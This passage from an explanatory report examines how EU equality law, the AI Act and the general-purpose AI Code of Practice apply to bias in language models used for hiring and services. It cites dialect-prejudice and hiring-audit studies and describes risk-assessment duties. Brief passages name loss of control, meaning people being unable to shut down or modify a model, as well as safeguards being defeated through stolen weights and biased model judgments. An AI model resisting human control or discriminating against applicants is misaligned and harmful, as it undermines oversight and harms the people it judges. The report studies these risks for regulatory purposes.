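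Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, reviewed the case law and concluded that EU law deliberately has no fixed test for discrimination. Judges decide in each case which people are comparable, which disadvantage counts and how large it must be. The paper calls this "contextual equality". It lets courts deal with situations that no legislator foresaw, but the firm in Lyon cannot know before it sells the tool what gap a court would accept.

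The applicant may never see the figures. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected candidate has no right under the directives to learn whether the employer hired someone else, or why. It added that if the employer refuses to disclose anything, a national court may count that against it. In the earlier *Danfoss* case, employees of a Danish company could not tell how their pay was set, and women earned less on average. The Court required the company to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. A bank that cannot explain its tool's rankings could face the same burden of proof once the shortlisting rates are known.

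Sometimes even the employer lacks the figures, because it usually knows its applicants' sex but not their ethnic origin or sexual orientation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that detecting and correcting bias often requires processing data on the characteristics that equality law protects, so data protection law also applies. It also reports that many commentators have turned to data protection law to make up for weak enforcement of equality law.

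### Fairness metrics and the courts

Computer scientists measure unequal treatment with fairness metrics, some of which fit the legal questions better than others. The simplest, demographic parity, requires equal selection rates, and the bank's tool fails it. Equal opportunity requires equal selection rates only among qualified people. Suppose that 100 of the men and 60 of the women were qualified, and that everyone the tool shortlisted was qualified. The tool would then have chosen 60 of the 100 qualified men and 36 of the 60 qualified women, which is 60% of each group, so it would meet equal opportunity.

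The bank cannot satisfy both metrics here without shortlisting unqualified people or nobody at all. If it shortlisted 48 qualified men and 48 qualified women, the selection rates would be equal, but it would choose 48% of the qualified men and 80% of the qualified women. Meding cites research on "fairness hacking", where a company reports whichever of the conflicting metrics makes its system look fair. A court would also want to know who decided that only 60 women were qualified. If the label came from managers who had underrated women for years, the tool would meet the metric for qualified applicants by repeating the managers' judgments.

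Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity, a measure closer to what courts do. It compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, first overall and then within categories that are legitimate to consider. In the example, women are 164 of the 304 people rejected (54%) and 36 of the 96 shortlisted (37.5%), so there is an overall disparity. But suppose the bank was filling two kinds of job, and shortlisted 36% of both male and female applicants for the first and 12% of both for the second. If 150 men and 50 women applied for the first, and 50 men and 150 women for the second, the bank would still shortlist 60 men and 36 women in total.

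This could be a good answer to the claim, but the result depends on which categories the court accepts as legitimate, and no metric can determine which ones are. If the bank had advertised the first job mainly to men, separating the jobs would hide the discrimination. Wachter and colleagues offer their measure as evidence for judges to interpret. Weerts, Xenidis and Tarissan (2023) make a similar point in the subtitle of *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, "Or Why the Law ...". They analysed well-known examples of algorithmic unfairness alongside EU case law, and found that both computer scientists and lawyers often leave their moral assumptions unstated.

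### A story, a dialect and a remark about tenants

Equality law can deal with ranking tools relatively easily because they sort people, and a court can compare one person with another. Most of the text that language models produce doesn't sort anyone. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a legal study of generative AI, argues that anti-discrimination law compares a challenged practice with a neutral baseline, and that generative AI has no such baseline. This argument is weak for CV tools, because the same CV under another name can serve as the baseline, but much stronger for a generated story.

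A chatbot's bedtime story about a hospital is biased if every surgeon in it is a man and every nurse is a woman, but nobody loses a job, a flat or a loan because of it. There is also no obvious standard to compare the story with, since no rule sets how many surgeons in a story should be women. The directive on sex discrimination in goods and services does not cover education or media content, so a school or children's publisher that used the story would probably not breach it.

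The same stereotyping can be unlawful in a job advertisement. If a clinic asks the model for a German advertisement and publishes one for a *Krankenschwester*, a word for a female nurse, the advertisement suggests that the job is only for women. A rejected man could use it as evidence of discrimination. The clinic would be responsible, even though the stereotype came from the model.

Users who write in a dialect may get worse answers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave poorer responses to informal prompts in a range of English dialects, partly because the models understood those prompts less well. A public chatbot is a service, so its provider could be a defendant. But none of the directives names language or dialect as a protected ground, so a claimant would have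 to argue that worse answers put people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage.

The Court of Justice treats ethnic origin as a combination of factors, such as language, religion, culture and background, and no single factor is enough. A user whose German shows the influence of Romani might therefore have a case for indirect discrimination, though a Bavarian probably would not. In 2010 a labour court in Stuttgart dismissed the claim of a woman whose job application was returned marked "Ossi", slang for an East German, with a minus sign beside it. The court did not consider East Germans an ethnic group. Even if a claimant could rely on a protected ground, the provider could argue that its poorer service was justified because little text exists in the dialect. Courts have not yet decided how much a provider must spend to improve the service.

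A demeaning statement about a group can breach the directives even without an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian door-fitting firm said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. No rejected applicant came forward, but the Court of Justice still found direct discrimination because such a statement is likely to deter people from applying. In 2020 it took a similar view of an Italian lawyer who said on the radio that he would never employ gay people, although his firm was not recruiting at the time.

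Both statements concerned access to jobs. If a chatbot on a letting agency's website says that the agency prefers not to rent to Turkish families, *Feryn* would be a strong precedent against the agency, because the race directive also covers housing. The directives do not apply if a general chatbot tells a user that Turkish families make bad tenants, because nobody is offering or refusing a flat, though that answer may reach far more people. *Epistemic Subordination* cites the argument that lawmakers designed anti-discrimination law for individual misconduct by identifiable actors, which explains the difference.

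### The dialect experiments of 2024

Researchers can measure bias in a model whether or not that bias would be unlawful. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments on dialect. The experiments adapt a method from linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge the same message in two accents or languages without knowing that nothing else has changed.

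The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a version of each in standard American English with the same meaning. They put each version into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with words like "lazy" or "intelligent". They never mentioned race. In a second set, the tweets differed in content as well as dialect, which is more realistic but less controlled. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

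The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly to speakers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When asked explicitly about African Americans, it produced "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Across the models, the hidden associations with speakers of the dialect were less favourable than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933.

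The models also made hypothetical decisions about speakers of each dialect. They matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English to jobs such as professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Because no court decides a case on one tweet, these figures are a poor guide to how often a real system would go wrong, but they do show that dialect alone changed the outcome.

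Larger models understood African American English better and expressed less open prejudice, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Training on human ratings did not remove it either. GPT-3.5 had this training and GPT-3 did not. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives they used openly about African Americans rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while the score for hidden associations barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. A company that tested only what its model said about named groups would have seen a large improvement. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and train against open racism because they know about it, but do not address the subtler kind.

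### Newer models and European languages

All the models in those experiments are now obsolete, but later work on German suggests that the problem persists. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 Wikipedia texts in seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German, and paired each with a standard German version. They showed both versions to ten models as the work of two writers. The models were asked to assign adjectives to the writers in one task and to make a recommendation in another, such as which of two job seekers should visit the stall for psychiatrists and which should visit the one for farmworkers.

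A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the stereotype, 0 that it had no tendency either way, and −1 that it always went against the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the tasks about education, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95 times in 100. Of 120 combinations of model, trait and way of presenting the dialect, 117 showed a significant bias in the recommendations. The larger model in a family was again the more biased one, in all 22 significant comparisons where the models saw only the texts. The bias was usually stronger when the models were simply told that a writer used a dialect.

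To check whether irregular spelling alone explained the results, the researchers added random errors to standard German. For most traits, the models rated the dialect more harshly than the misspelled standard German. However, the scores exaggerate the practical effect because the task forced a choice. Under that constraint, a model with a very slight bias will assign the Bavarian to farm work every time.

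Kondapally and colleagues found that bias against African American English also generally grew when models compared texts side by side. They had three models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, first one tweet at a time and then in pairs. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gaps in ratings were about 52% larger on average when it compared tweets. Retraining one model to give both versions of a tweet the same score reduced some gaps when it rated tweets singly, but did not do so reliably when it compared them. A company that tests its CV tool on one application at a time may therefore underestimate the tool's bias when it ranks applications against each other.

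*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 language models for gender stereotypes in English and 29 other European languages. In every language, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. These stereotypes were stronger in larger models, and training models to follow instructions did not remove them.

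Results on hiring have changed more. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer whether to invite each one to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, invited candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Every later model showed either no significant gap or a gap in the opposite direction, up to 3.01 points in favour of Black candidates and 5.80 in favour of women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

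The reversal is no defence in the EU, because the directives protect men as well as women. The Court of Justice allows employers to favour an under-represented sex only within narrow limits. For example, they may do so when choosing between equally qualified candidates, but not automatically. A preference that nobody at the bank knew about would be very unlikely to qualify. With 200 applicants of each sex, a gap of 5.8 percentage points would mean that the bank invited about 12 fewer men than women.

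A model can favour women in one task and men in another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs. Each CV had versions for two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. Part of the gap came from wording the researchers had deliberately added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with otherwise identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models but not others. An employer that checked only its shortlists for discrimination would miss a gap in pay offers.

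Hiding the applicant's name is the obvious remedy, but the evidence on it is mixed. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. But many applicants now have a model write their CVs. Leininger and colleagues had several models write German CVs from 30 real, anonymous profiles, each under 40 different names, then removed the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple statistical program could still reliably tell which CVs a model had written for a woman, because the model had used slightly different neutral words. It was much worse at telling CVs written for Turkish names from those written for German names. The study does not show that a ranking tool would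 use these differences in wording.

None of these audits covers the most capable models of late 2026, and the large hiring studies mostly concern the United States or Japan. Their gaps are also much smaller than the 12 points in the bank example. Swapping names isolates one cause, but a real shortlist also reflects career breaks, part-time work, degree subjects and all other differences between the men and women who apply. A court considering indirect discrimination would look at the combined effect.

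### COMPL-AI and the limits of a score

The AI Act gives developers no list of bias tests, so researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI proposed one in *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024). They started from six ethical principles in the Act's recitals, including transparency and "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", translated these into technical requirements, and looked for an existing public test of each. According to *VERA* (2026), which presents a dashboard for assessing language models in light of the Act, 12 of the 18 requirements have such tests.

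COMPL-AI separates bias (how a model portrays groups) from fairness (whether it treats people differently in a concrete task). One of its three bias tests is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ). A typical item describes two people and asks a question that the description does not answer. A question in a German version might draw on the stereotype that girls are bad at maths. If the text does not say whether the girl or the boy failed the exam, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the girl has relied on the stereotype. One of the fairness tests checks whether a model's estimate of a person's income depends on their sex. To measure toxicity, COMPL-AI has the model continue both harmless and toxic passages, and a second program rates the results.

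The researchers tested 12 models in 2024, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, and converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, among their weakest results, and between 0.96 and 0.99 on the principle that includes toxicity. By these tests, developers had largely stopped their models from producing abuse in response to ordinary prompts but had made less progress on bias, which fits what Hofmann and colleagues found about open and hidden racism. The researchers had also planned to check the models' training data for toxic sentences and for hostile language around words for particular groups, but they did not have access to the data.

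COMPL-AI has kept a public leaderboard, but its developers say that it is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding. *VERA* adds that COMPL-AI is not part of the technical standards being written for the Act.

Even an official score could not establish that a model is lawful. A figure of 0.68 is an average over different tests, and no provision of EU law attaches any consequence to it. The tests may also use the wrong stereotypes. BBQ reflects American society, so *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) checked each stereotype before adapting the test to Spain, changed some, and added others from a public survey. The Spanish and Catalan versions contain 27,320 questions each.

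Some scores do not show which group a model favours. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six older models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German, asking each model ten times to choose between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical version. The score measures how lopsided the ten choices were, so a model that always rejected the stereotype would get the same maximum score as one that always followed it. Choosing by coin toss would give an average score of about 0.25. Several of the commercial models scored below that, but this is only weak evidence about whether they were fair.

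The larger problem is that a benchmark tests a model in isolation, while equality law concerns what an employer or service provider does to people. Using a model with a poor score only to write recipes breaks no equality law, while a model with an excellent score may still discriminate once the firm in Lyon has fine-tuned it on old hiring records and told it to value unbroken careers. A good benchmark result could support only the firm's claim that it chose the model carefully. A better test for the bank would be to run its own past applications through the finished tool, with the names changed and the candidates ranked together as they would be in practice, and then compare the shortlists for each job.

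## Systemic risk and the duties on the most capable models

Equality law seldom applies to the company that trained a language model, and the AI Act's basic duties for that company mostly concern documents. The few companies whose models present systemic risk must also look for certain large-scale risks before release and reduce the ones they find. Whether discrimination is one of those risks depends largely on one word in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

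### The definition in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) sets three conditions for a systemic risk, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues treat all three as essential in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

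Suppose the Californian company's model gives lower scores to CVs with Turkish names. If hundreds of firms build hiring tools on it, the bias spreads along the value chain. It harms a fundamental right, and at that scale it probably affects the market significantly. Whether it is a systemic risk depends on the meaning of "specific". If the word means that only advanced capability can create the risk, the bias is not systemic, because a much weaker model can mark down the same names. If it is enough that advanced capability makes the risk much larger, the bias may qualify.

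The risk of biological weapons makes it easier to justify extra duties on the most capable models. A weak model can do little more than repeat what a search engine finds, but a very capable one might guide a novice through the steps at which amateurs usually fail.

Besides the compute threshold, Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. A model can therefore be classified as having systemic risk because a great many people use it, but Article 3(65) still defines each systemic risk in terms of capabilities. Much of the dispute about discrimination comes from this mismatch.

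### The four duties in Article 55

Beyond the basic duties, providers of these models must test and evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity, according to a summary by the Italian news agency ANSA (2025). Testing usually includes red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Cybersecurity helps prevent harmful output because anyone who steals a model's parameters can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

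A provider can show that it meets these mandatory duties by following the safety chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) said that following the Code would earn a "presumption of compliance", but the final text expressly states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

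### From identifying a risk to reporting it

If the Californian company signs the safety chapter, it must write a framework explaining how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

The company begins by listing risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. It looks at five types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It then examines the nature and possible sources of each risk on the list and keeps those that it judges to be systemic. Whatever it concludes, it must add the four specified systemic risks:

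- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps someone to carry out an attack or cause an accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to design or acquire.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

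The Article 5 ban on manipulation can apply to a conversation with a single user, but the specified systemic risk of manipulation concerns influence over whole populations or very powerful people.

For every risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and tests whether the model could cause it. It also gathers information from sources outside the model, such as incident databases or interviews with vulnerable groups. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". After release, the company must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

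Next, the company decides whether each risk is acceptable, using its own written criteria. For the four specified risks, these must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier the model has not reached. For example, one tier for cyber offence might be the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in common software without help. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model and users can get round safeguards. It may release the model only if it finds every systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

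ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch organisation that helped draft the Code, objects that systemic risks are inherently unacceptable and that commercial companies should not judge them. The first objection goes too far, because no test can reduce an estimate of risk to zero. The second is more serious, because the company that profits from a release also writes and applies the criteria, and its outside evaluators have no veto.

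If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it and assess the model again. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor inputs and outputs, restrict access or withhold the model. The Code also lists filtering the training data as an example, but does not require signatories to do it. The measures the company chooses must withstand attempts to defeat them.

The company must also protect the model's parameters against insiders and against outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This part of the chapter does not apply if anyone can already download a more capable model.

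Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed, describe the tests and their results, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first. Companies must normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

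### Where discrimination and hateful content appear

Discrimination and hateful content both appear in the Code's appendices, with different consequences in each:

| Part of the Code | What it mentions | Effect on a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.1, types of risk | Non-discrimination, and illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, as examples | Must draw upon the examples when listing possible risks |
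| Appendix 1.3, sources of risk | "Discriminatory bias", as a tendency of a model | Must consider it as a possible cause of a systemic risk |
| Appendix 1.4, specified risks | Exploitation based on protected characteristics, within harmful manipulation | Must always assess harmful manipulation |

The Californian company therefore cannot ignore discrimination when it draws up its list. But it can drop the risk at the next step if it concludes that biased rankings are not specific to high-impact capabilities. It then writes no scenarios about them, runs no tests for them and does not decide whether they are acceptable. It still has to describe in the Model Report how it identified risks of these types, so the AI Office can question its reasoning. It cannot drop the risk of biological weapons in this way, even if it is sure that its model has no capabilities in biology.

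The reference to protected characteristics in Appendix 1.4 covers a narrow set of cases. Harmful manipulation would include a model helping someone send tailored lies about voting to millions of people of Turkish origin, but not a biased CV-ranking tool, because ranking CVs is not an attempt to change what the applicants believe or do.

Some of the Code's methods suit discrimination badly, even when a company keeps it on its list. A signatory can skip some of the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks. A low score is reassuring on a test of skill at making weapons, but on the bias test BBQ it means that the model relies more on stereotypes. A sensible company would reverse the scale, but Samwald and colleagues evidently wrote the rule with dangerous skills in mind.

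The same test of specificity applies to hateful and sexual content. Appendix 1.1 lists child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among its examples, but small "nudification" apps produce such images without an advanced general-purpose model. xAI had signed the safety chapter months before the Grok image case, yet on a strict reading of the test it could have decided that these images were not a systemic risk.

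### The March 2025 draft and the final text

The drafters changed their treatment of discrimination several times. In the first draft, they listed it last among the systemic risks and dealt with it "quite narrowly", according to the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024). The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made only the four risks above compulsory. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that it moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, together with risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes.

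Two weeks later, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that the draft made mandatory duties "entirely voluntary". Fortune (2025) reported that these duties included testing whether models might allow wide-scale discrimination.

The final text of July 2025 dropped the optional list. ALLAI welcomed this and concluded that the Code no longer treated risks to fundamental rights as secondary. That conclusion is too generous, because the same four risks are still the only ones that every signatory must assess in full, and discrimination must still pass the test of specificity first. But the complaint that signatories may ignore discrimination applies only to the March draft, since they must now consider it and account for how they did so.

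Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations for Parliament, said that Parliament's negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But he also joined other members in alleging that late changes had weakened the rules on assessing and mitigating risk. CCIA Europe, an industry association, still found the text too prescriptive.

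The case for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list rests on three claims: that the Act's definition excludes it, that bias does not come from advanced capability, and that other laws deal with it better. Civil society groups disputed all three in March 2025. Their arguments about the definition and capability also apply to the final text, because it kept the specificity test.

### Whether the definition excludes discrimination

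When the Commission published the final text, the experts who chaired the drafting issued a statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They called the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and they urged the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier.

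CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that this approach adds a second test. A model must first qualify as presenting systemic risk, and then each risk must follow from its most advanced capabilities. CDT would look instead at the scale of a model's impact. It also points to Recital 110 of the Act, which lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace this recital to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code under which developers of advanced AI should also address bias. Laura Caroli, a co-author, worked on the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

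CDT's complaint about a second hurdle is weak, because Article 3(65) contains it and a recital cannot override an article. But courts use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "specific" is unclear. If no form of bias could be specific to high-impact capabilities, the example in Recital 110 would have no purpose.

Recital 111 supports both sides. Its text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", which supports the drafters, but the same sentence recognises that a model may also present systemic risk because of its reach. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note, for example, that DeepSeek's R1 fell below the compute threshold, by its makers' account, but that the Commission could still have designated it because of its number of users. If every systemic risk had to arise solely from frontier capability, the company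 might then have had few such risks to assess, and the designation would have achieved little.

The Act is probably better read as requiring some real link between a risk and advanced capability, but not as ruling out discrimination in advance.

### Whether bias comes from advanced capability

The strongest point in the drafters' favour is that old and small models discriminate too. CDT replies by citing the dialect experiments, in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. The chairs' statement does not address this research.

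Under the Code, a risk that increases with a model's capabilities has a contributing characteristic of systemic risk, but it must also have the essential characteristic of being specific to high-impact capabilities. The experiments support only the first, since the smaller models also showed prejudice. Some kinds of bias also do not increase as models improve. In the hiring tests described earlier, the preference for white and male names disappeared or reversed after GPT-3.5.

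The same objection would apply to two of the specified risks, though, because small models can write phishing emails and propaganda. The Code nevertheless treats cyber offence and harmful manipulation as systemic because advanced models could greatly increase what an attacker can do. By the same reasoning, discrimination should count as systemic wherever someone can show that advanced models greatly increase it.

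The best candidate for a systemic risk may be the way employers use capable models, more than the models' biases. No bank would have let GPT-2 run its recruitment, but it might let an AI agent of 2026 write the job advertisement, read the applications and reject most applicants before a person reads their applications. The bank would hand over this work only because the model was so competent, and even a modest bias could then decide the outcome of thousands of applications.

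A related argument is that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished systems than in models. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen signed by groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the 5Rights Foundation, responds that pretraining and fine-tuning help create these risks. Both arguments are partly right. The firm in Lyon can add its own bias, but it can also inherit bias that only the developer could have found before release.

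*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in five fields, including discrimination and bias, about 27 possible safety measures. The specialists considered a wide range of these measures both effective and technically feasible. The survey recorded opinions and did not test the measures on models.

### Whether other laws are enough

The March draft justified the optional list by stating that the risks on it were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". It named the Act's rules for systems, data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms.

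CDT found gaps in each law. If a product built on a general-purpose model is not high-risk, the AI Act's main protections against discrimination do not apply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users technical information, and these may not include bias embedded in another company's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from the largest platforms and search engines. The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess fundamental rights, and CDT treats data protection law mainly as an answer to privacy risks.

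The drafters' list, as CDT quotes it, does not mention the equality directives. Those directives would help a rejected applicant against the bank, but would not require the Californian company to test its model before selling it.

Since March 2025, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules for hiring until December 2027, so the main alternative in the AI Act will not be available for longer than the drafters expected. But the EU has also designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, so OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights from January 2027, at least for part of the service.

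Legally, the existence of other laws should not decide whether the Code can leave out discrimination. If discrimination meets the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), a provider must assess it even if other companies have duties of their own, as *Civil society's urgent warning* argues. If it does not, the drafters can leave it out whether or not other laws cover it. Other laws are a policy reason for leaving it out, and a reasonable one when those laws work. In their July statement, the chairs accepted that the Code is only part of a wider set of rules and that some legal gaps remain, such as weak protection for whistleblowers.

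### Who has signed and what companies assess

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. ALLAI reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code could harm innovation in Europe. A company that does not sign has the same duties under Article 55 if its model presents systemic risk, but must show another way that it meets them.

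The list does not show how many of the 21 have committed to the safety chapter. The European Commission says the chapter is optional for providers that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. That probably includes several of the smaller companies.

ALLAI observes that the chapter largely formalises what leading companies were already doing under documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The drafters had presented this overlap as an advantage of the March draft because it would make compliance easier. But the companies' documents had mostly left out discrimination. *Civil society's urgent warning* found that all but one of the frameworks the drafters had cited made no meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse content. It named Meta's and Google's as examples that omitted bias and discrimination.

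Those frameworks dated from early 2025 or before, so they do not show how signatories have treated discrimination since the final Code required them to consider it. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because a company that drops discrimination from its assessment early can publish a summary of the risks it kept, and only the AI Office is entitled to the full report.

The signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes the taskforce's third meeting, which covered manipulation scenarios and forecasting when models will reach higher levels of capability.

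### Discrimination as a serious incident

A company that never assessed discrimination as a systemic risk may still have to report a case of it. The AI Act's category of serious incidents includes infringements of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as CDT points out. The Code sets a deadline for each kind of incident, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
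|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code's wording requires harm to health or property to be serious, but sets no such threshold for an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, so one unlawful rejection could be enough. If the bank in Frankfurt turned down Ayşe Yılmaz because the model scored her name lower, the bank broke a duty that comes from the EU's race directive, and the model contributed to the breach. The Californian company might object that directives bind private employers only through national law, so the bank infringed German law, not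 EU law, but that would be a narrow reading of a rule meant to protect fundamental rights.

Biased or hateful output is reportable only if it contributes to a breach of the law, as it probably would if a letting agency's chatbot turned away Turkish families.

The first report must cover the harm, the events that led to it and the person or group affected. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

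CDT sees the reporting duty as evidence that legislators wanted the rules for models to protect fundamental rights. The duty does not prove that discrimination is a systemic risk, since a law can require companies to report more than they must predict. But signatories have to take serious incidents into account when they next identify risks, so a series of reports about biased hiring would make it harder for the Californian company to drop discrimination from its list again.

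The company first has to learn of the incident. Signatories must monitor sources such as media reports and incident databases, and make it easier for customers and users to report problems. The company need only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed to an infringement. But a rejected applicant seldom knows that a language model ranked her CV, or whose model it was, and the bank has little reason to disclose that it may have broken the law.

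## High-risk uses and the duty to examine training data for bias

Article 10 is the AI Act's most direct rule on biased training data. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data sets for bias and take measures against any it finds. But much of the bias in a language model comes from text the model's developer chose, and it is unclear whether Article 10 covers that text when another company builds the high-risk system.

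### How a use makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 of the Act in two ways. The first is to be a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under EU law, or a safety component of one. The second, which matters more for language models, is to have a use listed in Annex III. The list covers specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A use missing from the list is not high-risk in this second way, however harmful, unless the Commission adds it by delegated act.

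A system falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses if its intended purpose appears there. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the intended purpose as the only test, so a provider cannot take a CV-ranking tool off the list by adding a human reviewer.

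The Commission was supposed to issue these guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The draft appears to be the latest version. Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

The draft contains dozens of examples, including these:

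| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
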